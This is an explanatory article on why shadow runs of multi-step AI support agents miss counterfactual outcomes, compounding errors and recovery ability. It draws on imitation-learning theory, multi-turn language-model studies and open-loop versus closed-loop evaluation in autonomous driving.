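# What shadow testing of multi-step AI agents cannot observe

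## What does a shadow run record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent works on a task over several steps by sending messages and calling tools, such as an order database or a payment service. Companies use agents for customer support, claims and other office work. Before an agent goes live, many companies put it through a shadow run, in which it sees the same cases as a human worker and proposes actions, but only the human's actions take effect. Once the agent is live, its messages reach customers and its actions change real systems. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* lists shadow runs as the last of four layers of agent testing, after tests of single components, of components working together and of whole workflows. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for work shared by people and agents, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) ask for a visible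 shadow mode so that companies can evaluate new agents before their outputs affect anyone.

Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode*, the documentation of a help-desk product, describes an example. An incoming email goes to a human as usual. The agent also classifies it, looks up relevant articles and drafts a reply, which appears in the ticket as a private note. When the agent's timer for closing an inactive ticket runs out, the closing message goes into a note and the ticket stays open. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* uses the word "shadow" differently. It calls a preview of proposed actions "staged" mode and keeps "shadow evaluation" for runs that carry out real writes on a safe target outside production. By the definition above, only the staged mode is a shadow run.

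### The log of one case

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel worth £40 has not arrived. A human support worker checks with the carrier and offers a replacement. The agent, running in shadow mode, would have refunded the customer at once.

| Line | Human's action (carried out) | What came back | Agent's proposal (not carried out) | Absent from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the order record | Shipped six days ago, value £40 | Open the order record | Nothing at this line |
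| 2 | Asks the carrier to trace the parcel | Last scan four days ago, presumed lost | Refund £40 and tell the customer | Whether the refund would have gone through; the customer's reply to it; whether the parcel turned up later |
| 3 | Offers a replacement | "Yes please. Can it come by Friday?" | Offer a replacement | What the agent would have done after its own refund |
| 4 | Orders the replacement by express and confirms | "Thank you" | Order the replacement by express and confirm | The same |
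| 5 | Closes the case | Rating of 5 out of 5 | Close the case | The rating a refunded customer would have given |

The human's actions and their results form a trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions in a case from opening to outcome. The agent has no trajectory of its own, only one proposal per line of the record. It made each proposal after reading a prefix, the part of the human's trajectory up to that line.

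Line 2 is the divergence, the first step at which the agent's proposed action differs from the human's in a way that could change what follows. A dashboard would show agreement on four lines out of five, or 80%, but three of those four matches come after the divergence, in a situation the agent would not have reached. If it had refunded the £40, it would have had no carrier's report to read and no obvious reason to offer a replacement.

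The log also does not show whether the refund was a mistake. The customer might have been delighted, or might have wanted the goods. The parcel might have turned up the next day, leaving the company without the goods or the money. The log does not record the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the agent's action had gone ahead.

Identifying where an agent diverged from a human takes judgement, since many differences between two workers change nothing. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe a support agent at the company T-Tech. Their offline tests counted a proposal as right if it matched the recorded human action, using exact text for most actions and approximate text for messages. But workers can often do the same job by several routes, which the researchers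 call the multiple paths problem. They later analysed 9,370 rejections of suggestions the agent made to working staff, and attributed 37.2% to the worker's preferences or to optional steps. A raw mismatch rate therefore overstates how often the agent would have changed the course of a case, and it gives a harmless reordering of two lookups the same weight as a mismatch over a refund.

### Three set-ups and their blind spots

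In the parcel log, the tester resets the agent to the human's history at every step. The refund at line 2 is gone by line 3, so the agent never has to deal with its consequences. Evaluations on recorded conversations often work this way. In the static track of *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing software that chooses among language models, nine models answered every recorded turn of 3,996 conversations, each in its original context. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, supplies the whole history and scores only the reply to the last turn. The stated reason is that even a slight difference between the first reply and the transcript can invalidate the user's later recorded turns. Resetting gives every system identical conditions, but it hides whatever depends on the agent's own earlier actions, including whether the agent would have noticed and repaired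 an error or built further errors on it.

A tester can instead let the agent keep running on its own and answer its tool calls with placeholders. Katta's *agent-shadow-mode* describes a small software library that does this, written after an agent with a faulty loop sent 140 emails in 12 minutes. Each log entry holds the tool's name, the arguments, a timestamp, a flag for shadow mode, and fields for a result and an error. In shadow mode the result field stays empty, and the agent receives a placeholder that only repeats its own call. Unless the tester exempts read-only tools, the order lookup at line 1 also returns a placeholder, and the agent must decide about a refund without knowing the price.

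Katta warns that an agent that branches on returned values will branch differently in a shadow run than it would live, and plans a mode in which tools that read data run for real. That mode would supply the order record, but not the payment system's response to a refund that nobody made or the customer's answer to a message that nobody sent. Compared with resetting, the placeholder run adds the agent's own sequence of calls, so a runaway loop may appear in the log before it sends anyone real messages.

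In other shadow runs the agent gives only a final recommendation, so the run doesn't show how it would have handled the intermediate steps. In the parcel case, the agent would read the finished file and answer "refund", "replace" or "refuse". The file would already contain the carrier's report, which exists only because the human asked for it, so the result wouldn't show whether the agent would have asked for it too.

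*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system of this type that judges appeals over damaged parcels at a large logistics carrier. The system gave reference answers while human auditors still decided every case, and the study treated the auditors' decisions as correct. On three sets of cases, the system matched the auditors 79.6%, 77.3% and 76.8% of the time. A rule that approved every appeal would have matched them 74.6%, 76.6% and 74.6% of the time, so most of the system's match rate reflects how often auditors approve. The paper also scores how well the system finds rejections. The system scored between 0.38 and 0.50 out of 1, while the always-approve rule scores zero. Both measures compare the system with the auditors, so they don't show whether the auditors were right.

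### The outcome nobody observed

Statisticians write Y(d) for the outcome that would follow if someone took decision d. Line 2 of the parcel case has at least two such outcomes, Y(trace) and Y(refund). The human traced the parcel, so the log contains Y(trace) but not Y(refund). In general, the log contains Y(human's action), and it contains Y(agent's action) only when the two actions are the same. Running the shadow test for another month adds more cases with the same kind of outcome missing. Other records, in which a worker did refund at once, offer indirect evidence about Y(refund), and a family of estimators reweights such records to estimate it.

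The gap has a longer history in loan and bail decisions, where it is called selective labels because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a microlending company that recorded repayment only for the loans its officers approved. The repayment record showed who was right when an AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there was no repayment to check when the AI would have granted a loan that an officer had refused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail, where earlier decisions censor the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict.

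In the lending case, one can calculate how much uncertainty the gap creates. D'Amour, commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, considers the share of all applications, q, that officers refused and the AI would have approved. The cost of refusing a good borrower, relative to the cost of lending to a bad one, is ℓ. With a single group of officers and no further information about the applicants, the data can only narrow the difference in performance between the officers and the AI to a range of width (1 + ℓ)q. If q is 10% and the two errors are equally costly, the range is 20 percentage points wide, because the disputed applicants add 10 points to the AI's error rate if all would have defaulted and 10 points to the officers' if all would have repaid. A larger sample does not shrink this range.

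The parcel case is harder to score than the loan. Refusing a loan has a known result, that no money goes out, so one of the two types of disagreement can be scored. Tracing, refunding and replacing a parcel each have different consequences, and seeing the result of one doesn't show what the others would have led to. A support case also contains many decisions. The human and the agent agreed at line 1, but the 5 out of 5 at the end depended on everything the human did afterwards. It counts as the agent's result only if the agent would have made the same choices as the human at every later step. Even that assumes an action has the same effect whoever performs it, and customers may not treat a machine as they treat a person.

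### The customer's next message

A customer's reply is also an outcome, so the same gap exists within the conversation. At line 3 the customer writes, "Yes please. Can it come by Friday?" This reply fits an offer of a replacement but makes no sense after a refund. A tester who wants to continue past line 2 has two poor options. The tester can put the human's message back into the history, but then the agent continues a conversation it would not have had. Or the tester can keep the agent's message and attach the recorded reply to it.

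*Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, a practitioner post, describes this dilemma and argues that the result can count against a better model. In the parcel case, suppose the agent had offered a replacement and added that it would arrive by Friday. A live customer would have had little left to ask, but the recorded customer still asks about Friday because the human had not mentioned it. To a grader reading the combined conversation, the agent seems to have left a question open and then repeated itself, while the human's vaguer message fits the recorded reply. The post supports its argument with one anecdote, about a new model that won only 47% of comparisons with the old one, but the new model may simply have been no better.

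In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) measured a similar problem in booking systems, which researchers had long scored against recorded user turns. In their example, a user asks for Indian food and the system asks which area of town, but the recorded user replies that expensive would be great, because the original system had asked about price. They call this a policy mismatch, where a policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action from the history so far. One system succeeded in 85.4% of dialogues with recorded user turns and in 91.0% with a simulated user who responded to what it said. The system that ranked first on recorded turns did not rank first with the simulated user, although the leading systems were close. Some of the 5.6-point difference may come from the simulated user being easygoing rather than from removing the mismatch.

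Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, isolated the effect better. They paired a model that had passed a scenario with one that had failed it, each in its own conversation with a simulated user. Then they gave one model the user turns recorded with the other. Of the models that had failed, 45.8% now passed, and of those that had passed, 54.2% now failed. In a second version, which resembles a reset, a model received the other's entire history and wrote only the final reply. The verdict then changed for 62.5% of the models that had failed and 60.4% of those that had passed. When models got their own recordings back, the verdict changed in 3.6% of cases in the first version and in none in the second.

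The pairs were contested by design, so these rates do not carry over to conversations in general. But a borrowed history can make a weak agent look better as well as make a good one look worse. Averaging can also hide this distortion. On 200 matched tests, the overall pass rates looked close, at 32.5% with a fixed history, 35.0% with replayed user turns and 36.5% with a responsive user.

Recorded tool results have the same weakness. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study that replays recorded agent conversations, accepts a recorded result as a valid continuation only if the model makes the same call again, and allows up to eight attempts at each call. In 16.4% to 20.2% of the agent's turns, every attempt was the wrong type of turn, typically a tool call where the record had a question to the user. The researchers then had to add an instruction that forced the type. The mismatch is similar when an agent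 issues a refund where the human made an enquiry.

### How many cases stay on the human's path

If the final outcome counts for the agent only when the agent and human agree at every step, a smaller share of outcomes counts as cases get longer. Suppose they agree at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps. They then agree on all n steps of a case with probability pⁿ. With 95% agreement per step, they agree throughout 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of 20-step cases. With 90% agreement per step, the share is 12%. Doubling the length to 40 steps reduces the 36% to 13%. For them to agree throughout 90% of 20-step cases, agreement per step would have to reach about 99.5%.

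Real disagreements cluster in difficult cases rather than occurring independently, which raises the number of surviving cases and makes them less representative. Suppose half of all cases are routine, with 99% agreement per step, and half are difficult, with 91%. The average is still 95%. After 20 steps, 82% of the routine cases and 15% of the difficult ones survive, or 48% overall. Routine cases make up 84% of those that survive, so results based on the surviving cases mostly show how the agent performs on routine ones.

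Figures from T-Tech suggest that cases with several messages to customers are more likely to drop out. Borovkov and colleagues report that staff there accepted 85% to 92% of the agent's suggestions to click a control, close a chat or transfer one, but only 51% of its suggested messages to customers. If a shadow run matched human actions at these rates, a case with three messages would survive those three steps about 13% of the time, while a case with two clicks and a closure would usually survive. Acceptance is only a rough stand-in for agreement, because these workers were judging a suggestion in front of them and rejected some for reasons of taste.

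Showing workers the agent's suggestion can change what a shadow run records. In the shadow mode that Freshdesk describes, a human can read the agent's draft, copy it into the reply editor with one click, and send it with or without changes. A draft that the worker would never have written can then be recorded as the worker's own reply. High agreement in such a run may mean that the agent writes what workers would have written without it, or that workers are sending its drafts.

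However high the agreement is, the surviving cases cannot show whether the agent does better or worse than the human. The agent and the human did the same things in each of those cases, so their results are the same. Any difference between their results lies in the cases that dropped out.

### What shadow runs measure well

A shadow run can reveal many agent failures without showing what would have happened if the agent's actions had taken effect. For example, a refund call without an order number is malformed regardless of what the customer would have said next. The agent handles real inputs, including misspelled names, missing order numbers and attempts at fraud. AWS warns that teams that skip this stage release agents without knowing how they behave on edge cases and real traffic. *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing*, a practitioner's argument against reading too much into shadow results,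 still recommends the method for catching crashes on unexpected queries, malformed outputs and unforeseen rate limits. It treats a clean shadow run as a condition for going further, not as a reason to release.

The same goes for rule breaches that are visible in a single proposal. If the company forbids refunds before the carrier has traced the parcel, a reviewer can tell from the prefix and the proposal at line 2 alone that the agent broke the rule. Breaches that take several steps are harder to judge. Because of the reset, the agent's history contained no refund when it proposed the replacement at line 3. A reviewer who reads down the agent's column sees that replacement right after the refund at line 2, and could wrongly conclude that the agent tried to compensate the customer twice.

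Shadow testing works best for single judgements whose correct answer does not depend on the system's output. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020) describes a team that ran classifiers of customers' support messages in shadow and measured their precision and recall on live data within days. The shadow run left out nothing the team needed for this, because the right category for a message is the same whatever the classifier outputs. The team left the question of whether automatic answers would change what customers did to a live experiment.

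A shadow run records cost and delay only in part. The agent actually does the computing for each proposal, so the run measures the price and waiting time of each one directly. It cannot measure totals for a whole case, because the agent might have finished the parcel case two steps after the refund or taken ten more to handle a complaint. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with rationing agents' computing resources, reports a similar limit for its own shadow test. The test can confirm that the system runs stably and that its recommended actions stay within bounds, but it cannot estimate the savings in tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, unless someone logs actual use.

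## Why can an agent that matches the human at almost every step fail when it acts alone?

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains machines to copy human decisions, met this problem long before companies tested AI agents on office work. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learns to steer a car around a video game track. While a person drives, the program saves each screen image with the steering angle the person chose, and it then learns to predict the angle from the image. It predicts about as well on images held back from training as on the training images. But when it steers the car, it fails three or four times a lap, and more recordings don't fix this.

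The rule's steering determines which image comes next. A small error moves the car toward the edge of the road, where there are few recorded images because the person nearly always drove in the middle. The rule steers worse there, so the car drifts further. This is compounding error, in which an early mistake puts the agent in unfamiliar states, where further mistakes are more likely. Testing on the held-back images cannot reveal it, because they also come from the person's driving. A shadow run that resets the agent to the human's history at every step cannot reveal it either.

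### How fast the damage can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that when the agent acts alone, its expected total loss exceeds the human's by at most T²e. Here T is the number of steps in the task, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and e is the share of steps at which the agent's action differs from the human's, measured on the states the human visits. If mistakes did not affect later steps, one would expect only about Te mistakes.

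The proof assumes that the human always does the same thing in the same situation, and it considers the first step at which the agent's action differs from the human's. Up to that step, the agent is in states the human would also have reached, so the measured error rate still applies. The chance that the first difference comes at a given step is at most the error rate at that step, and these chances add up to at most Te over all T steps. After the first difference, the measurements no longer apply, so the proof assumes the worst case of one extra unit of cost at every remaining step, or at most T units. Multiplying Te by T gives T²e. The argument does not depend on how the agent learned, so the limit holds for a language model following written instructions as well as for a trained copy of the human.

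*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example that reaches the limit. The agent errs only at the first step, with probability eT, and an error there incurs the full cost at all T steps. Its expected cost is therefore (1 − eT) times the human's cost, plus T²e. With 20 steps and an error rate of 2%, the agent gets the first step wrong in 40% of cases and loses 20 units in each, or 8 on average across all cases. In a shadow run, each case continues from the human's correct first step, so a support agent that misread what 40% of customers wanted but agreed with the human at every later step would still score 98%.

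*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a smaller example with a single decision. One choice leads to a permanent state that earns 1 at every later step, and the other to a permanent state that loses 1. The expert makes the good choice 90% of the time and the copy 85%. Later rewards count for less, shrinking by a constant factor per step. If that factor is 0.95, the copy ends up 1.9 units behind the expert on average, and if it is 0.99, 9.9 units behind. The gap grows because the choice matters for longer, even though the difference in behaviour is five percentage points in both cases.

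### What recovery is worth

Errors usually occur throughout a case, not all at the start, and agents can repair some of them. Suppose an agent errs at 2% of steps in states the human reached, and each error puts it in a bad state when it is live. At each later step, it recovers with some fixed probability. The table gives the expected number of steps it spends in a bad state, including the step of the error itself.

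| Steps in the case | Errors scored on the human's states | Bad steps if it never recovers | Bad steps if it recovers with probability 1/10 | Bad steps if it recovers with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

If an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers, its chance of being in a bad state at step t is 1 − 0.98ᵗ, and it spends an expected 3.7 of 20 steps in a bad state. If it recovers with probability r at each step, its chance of being in a bad state is (1 − r) times that chance at the previous step, plus 2% of the chance that it was in a good state. Doubling the task from 20 to 40 steps multiplies the expected number of bad steps by about 3.5 if the agent never recovers, and by about 2 if r is 0.5. Bagnell therefore advises reading T as the time over which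 one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the whole task.

All of these agents would score 98% in a shadow run, because a run that resets the agent to the human's history never measures recovery. Two agents with identical shadow logs could act differently after the refund in the parcel case. One might notice that it had paid too early, tell the customer and ask the carrier for a trace, while the other might send a replacement on top of the refund.

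### Letting the agent make its own mistakes in training

Ross and colleagues address this problem with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which changes the states that the training data come from. The learner first trains on recordings of the human, as before. Then the learned policy acts, and the human says what they would have done at every state it reaches. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains again, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds, the human can take some of the steps so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. Bagnell reports that in the driving game, DAgger cut failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of examples from the human.

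DAgger reverses the roles in a shadow run. The agent acts, and the human's proposals are logged but not carried out. Only this arrangement collects data on what to do after the agent's errors, and it requires letting the agent act, either on real customers or in a simulation.

For an agent trained this way, the bound on the extra cost becomes roughly uTe, where e is the error rate on the agent's own states and u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the human took over immediately afterwards. The bound grows in proportion to T only if u stays about the same as tasks get longer, which happens when the human could correct the mistake within a few steps. An unnecessary lookup has a small u, but a refund the company cannot get back may have a large one. In the worst case, u is as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

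The guarantee also requires that some policy the learner can represent agrees well with the human across all the states collected, including the odd ones that early versions reached. The measure of error used in training must be bounded and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The simplest version of the theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. It guarantees that one of the policies trained along the way will be good, though not necessarily the last one. A shadow run measures neither u nor the error rate on the agent's own states.

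### When the growth is slower than quadratic

For some tasks, no learner can avoid quadratic growth in error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves this for a worst case in which even a learner that can question the human, as DAgger does, gains nothing over plain copying. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) describes such a case, in which the learner has some chance at each step of meeting a situation where it never saw the human act. It then has to guess, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess. The chance that it has already gone wrong grows with every step, and so does its total error.

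These are worst cases, though. The 2021 paper points out that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, a learner could copy the human perfectly from a single recording. So the example shows how much damage a given error rate can do, but not that a trained agent would have that error rate.

The proof of the T²e limit multiplies two quantities that need not both grow with T, so the limit can be lower in some cases. One is the penalty for a departure. If the penalty for a whole case is at most 1, for instance because the company only counts whether the complaint was resolved, the limit falls from T²e to Te.

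Under some conditions, the chance that the learner departs from the human at all during a case also doesn't grow with the number of steps, T. Suppose the learner uses one policy for all steps and picks the policy that makes the human's actions in n complete recordings most probable. Suppose also that the human always acts the same way in the same situation and follows a policy the learner can represent. Then the chance of departing anywhere in a case falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. It depends on how many policies the learner has to choose among, but not directly on T. If the human's choices vary at random, the improvement with n is slower. If the total loss in a case is also capped, the learner need not do worse on longer cases. In the worst cases, the result doesn't prevent the chance of departing from growing with T, because each step brings new situations that the learner has to master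 separately, which enlarges the set of policies to choose among.

Few companies can rely on that result for a support agent. Human workers differ from one another and from day to day, and a company that buys a general language model and gives it written instructions has not trained it on recordings of its workers. The first half of the argument is still useful, because a shadow run measures how often the agent departs from the human at least once in a case. If that happened in 1% of cases, the agent's average extra loss could be at most 1% of the worst possible loss on a case, assuming that customers react the same way to the agent as to a human. With 95% agreement per step and 20 steps, it happens in about 64% of cases, which raises the upper limit to about 64% of the worst possible loss, too high to be reassuring. The actual extra loss could be lower, and some of those departures may be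 improvements.

### An agent that reads its own mistakes

*Where to Look* (2026) tested a model that moves through a scene to reach a target viewpoint. In states an expert had reached, the model matched the expert's next action 72.1% of the time, but acting alone it completed only 9.4% of episodes, each about 30 decisions long. The paper attributes this gap to compounding error, because the model trained only on states the expert had reached and never learned to recover from mistakes. If mismatches had occurred independently and each had made the episode fail, the model would have completed fewer than 1 episode in 10,000. Many mismatches must therefore have been harmless or repairable, or must have clustered in the same episodes.

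Language models also compound errors in a way that a car does not, because their earlier mistakes stay in their input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of words with a number for each. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

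The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model updated its total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. At turn 100, accuracy was much higher when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone also lowered accuracy somewhat. A shadow run resembles the error-free history because the agent reads a competent worker's actions in place of its own mistakes.

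Larger models were no less affected by their earlier mistakes, but models that reason before answering were not. The finding therefore matters most for agents that answer without reasoning, which companies may choose to save time and money.

A failed action can make an agent less likely to complete its task even if it changes nothing in the world. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B carry out household tasks in a text simulation. They stopped it partway and inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, into its history. This changed neither the simulated household nor the number of actions the model had left, but its success rate fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the rate, so the failures themselves account for only 1.9 to 3.8 of those points.

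That is far less than a plain comparison of ordinary runs would suggest. The same model succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions and 8.2% of those with at least one. Harder tasks produce more errors and also fail more often, which probably explains much of that gap.

The increase can also be more than proportional to length. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) reports this in small language models fine-tuned for reasoning tasks, where each output feeds into the next step.

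### Early assumptions in conversation

Customers often leave out details that the agent needs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when those details arrive later. The study took complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function or a database query and split them into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces, and performance dropped even in conversations of only two turns.

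The models' best results fell only a little, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task widened greatly. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models guessing missing details, offering a complete answer too early, and then keeping that answer when later messages contradict it. The test was lenient in that the simulated user always supplied everything needed in the end, and the conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer. The researchers therefore expect a larger drop with real users, though a test with a simulated user cannot establish that.

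Newer work suggests that the problem persists but that training can reduce it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report that even frontier models do worse over several turns. They trained smaller models to give the same answers in a conversation as to a complete instruction, and these models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced between 70% and 90% of wrong final answers in such conversations to something in the model's earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last turn. These shares are rough because GPT-4o classified the errors.

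The cause of the drop is disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough, and that the drop comes from their misunderstanding what the user means. They report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding significantly reduces the drop.

On either explanation, a shadow run with resets hides most of the damage. Suppose the customer with the missing parcel had two open orders. The human asks which one is missing, while the agent assumes it is the newer one and proposes to trace it. At the next step, the history contains the customer's answer, so the agent works on the right order and agrees with the human until the case closes. The log shows one mismatch, which a reviewer might dismiss as a difference in style. Acting alone, the agent might have spent several messages on the wrong parcel,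 and the evidence above suggests it might have kept its assumption even after the customer corrected it.

### Agents that do better than their step scores

Since a reset hides recovery, it can also hide the strengths of an agent that recovers well. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found such agents in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They compared language models before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. For their main comparison of single steps, they used Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake, a grid maze, and on a programming task in which the model submits code, sees which tests it fails and tries again.

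They collected equal numbers of states from each version's runs and drew 16 next actions from each version at every state. In the maze, they could calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In the programming task, they scored each submission by the share of tests it passed. They also created error states by making a random move away from the goal or by having a weaker model damage the code.

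| Measure | Maze | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained version chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from there on, trained against untrained | 51.3% against 38.6% | 38.5% against 22.9% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts, all turns allowed | 72.4% against 61.6% | 59.0% against 48.3% |
| The same, with a quarter of the turns | 28.7% against 30.3% | 29.2% against 34.0% |

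The trained version completed more tasks, even though its choices in ordinary states were on average no better, and perhaps slightly worse. Its advantage appeared after errors and late in a task. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097.

Zhu and colleagues call their inserted errors proxies, because an agent's own errors may look different. They also tested both versions on 191 histories that each ended in a wrong tool call one of the versions had actually made. The trained version corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the untrained version 27.2%.

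Step scores can therefore underrate an agent as well as overrate it. A competent human's history contains few errors for the agent to repair, so in a shadow run these two versions might score the same, or the untrained one might score higher. The scoring methods may explain part of the result. The maze score values a move by what a perfect player could do next rather than what this agent would do, and the test score gives no credit for what the agent learns from a failed submission. A shadow run usually uses a different measure, agreement with a human.

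The pattern also depends on the training method. A method that gives credit for individual steps improved single moves in the maze as well as recovery, but did not consistently improve single steps on the programming task. When the researchers varied the number of turns allowed during training, the decline in step quality largely disappeared.

The trained version lost its advantage on both tasks when it had only a quarter of the turns, because it needed enough turns to try again. Zhu and colleagues warn that work with irreversible actions, such as financial transactions, may not allow retries. A support agent can repeat a search that found the wrong order, so a low step score may matter little for searches. But it may be unable to get back a refund it has already paid, so the quality of its first attempt at that decision matters more than its skill at recovery.

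## How well do scores on recorded human steps predict live results?

A reset can make an agent look better or worse than it would be live, so researchers have to measure how well step scores predict live results. This requires scoring the same system twice, once on recorded human steps and once acting alone. Researchers have done this for self-driving cars and for agents that operate computers and phones.

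Both fields distinguish open-loop evaluation, which scores actions on recorded states that those actions cannot change, from closed-loop evaluation, in which each action determines the next state. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of driving models, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that open-loop scores cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. Open-loop scores may still predict closed-loop results if systems that do well on one also tend to do well on the other.

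### What a recorded drive shares with a shadow run

In an open-loop driving test, the model receives the camera images from one moment of a human's drive and plans the car's path for the next few seconds. The tester scores the plan and moves on to another moment in the recording, with the car where the human steered it. A shadow run with resets tests an agent on a support case in the same way, so both tests include only states that a competent human reached.

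The analogy with driving has limits. Other drivers respond to a car's position and speed, while a customer forms an opinion of a message and can reply with anything. Steering errors can also be measured in metres, but there is no similar unit for the difference between a refund and an enquiry.

Closed-loop driving tests are also mostly simulated. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the high cost of road tests. In their simulator, the model controls its car, but the other traffic repeats recorded movements without reacting to it. Yang and colleagues describe results from real vehicles as scarce and hard to compare, because vehicles, sensors and routes differ between studies. The driving evidence therefore shows how well open-loop scores predict results in a simulator, and results on the road may differ.

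### Distance from the human's path

The simplest open-loop score is the distance between the model's plan and the path the human drove, and it has long been a poor predictor of live driving results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) found that squared error had a correlation of only 0.39 with driving success, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

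Error on recorded human driving has also been a poor predictor of driving scores for newer models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for seven methods to calculate the rank correlation between error and driving score, which is 1 if both put the methods in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Smaller errors should go with better driving, so a useful error measure would give a correlation near −1. The correlation was −0.36, which with seven methods is statistically indistinguishable from no relation. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score, and the method with the best driving score ranked fourth on error.

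Average distance from the human's path can still identify a very weak model. Yu and colleagues trained five models on the same recordings and tested them both on recorded steps and in live drives. One model, which used only the car's own past motion, missed the human's path by 8.36 m on average and completed 1% of its drives. Among the three most accurate models, a smaller error did not always go with a higher success rate. VAD had the smallest error, at 0.89 m, and succeeded in 35% of drives, while UniAD had an error of 1.08 m and succeeded in 47%.

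In one test, plans closer to the human's path even went with worse driving. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, let a model drive in a simulator and measured how far its plans lay from that path. The median distance was 1.2 m in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in those the model completed. The test covered one model on one set of scenes, and it was not purely open-loop because the model planned from positions it had reached itself. The comparison also pools all the episodes, so differences in speed or traffic may explain part of the result.

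A second experiment in the same paper gives a likelier reason why distance misleads. The researchers added a step that smooths the middle of each plan, so the car's controller can follow it more easily, without changing the end point. This changed the average distance from the human's path by about 3 cm but raised the model's simulator score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. The same step moved UniAD's plans 3 cm further from the human's path, and its score rose from 27.8 to 37.3. Small differences in a plan can therefore have a large effect when the car carries it out. Text matching has the same weakness, since a payment call with one wrong digit in the account number is almost identical to the human's but sends the money to the wrong person.

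### Scoring what an action would lead to

Another type of open-loop score estimates a plan's outcome instead of its similarity to the human's plan. NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, simulates each four-second plan against the recorded traffic. It checks whether the car would have caused a collision or left the road, and either failure can reduce the score to zero. Otherwise the score depends on how far the car got, how close it came to a collision and how comfortable the ride was.

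Wang and colleagues found eight methods with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test in which other traffic reacts. The rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.90, far stronger than for distance. Of NAVSIM's components, progress along the route predicted the closed-loop score best, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for the margin before a collision, and 0.45 for avoiding collisions.

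All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which left little variation to correlate, so the low figure for collisions doesn't mean that they are unimportant. A shadow run can have the same problem. If every candidate agent proposes a forbidden refund in fewer than 1% of cases, that rate won't help rank them, however much a forbidden refund costs.

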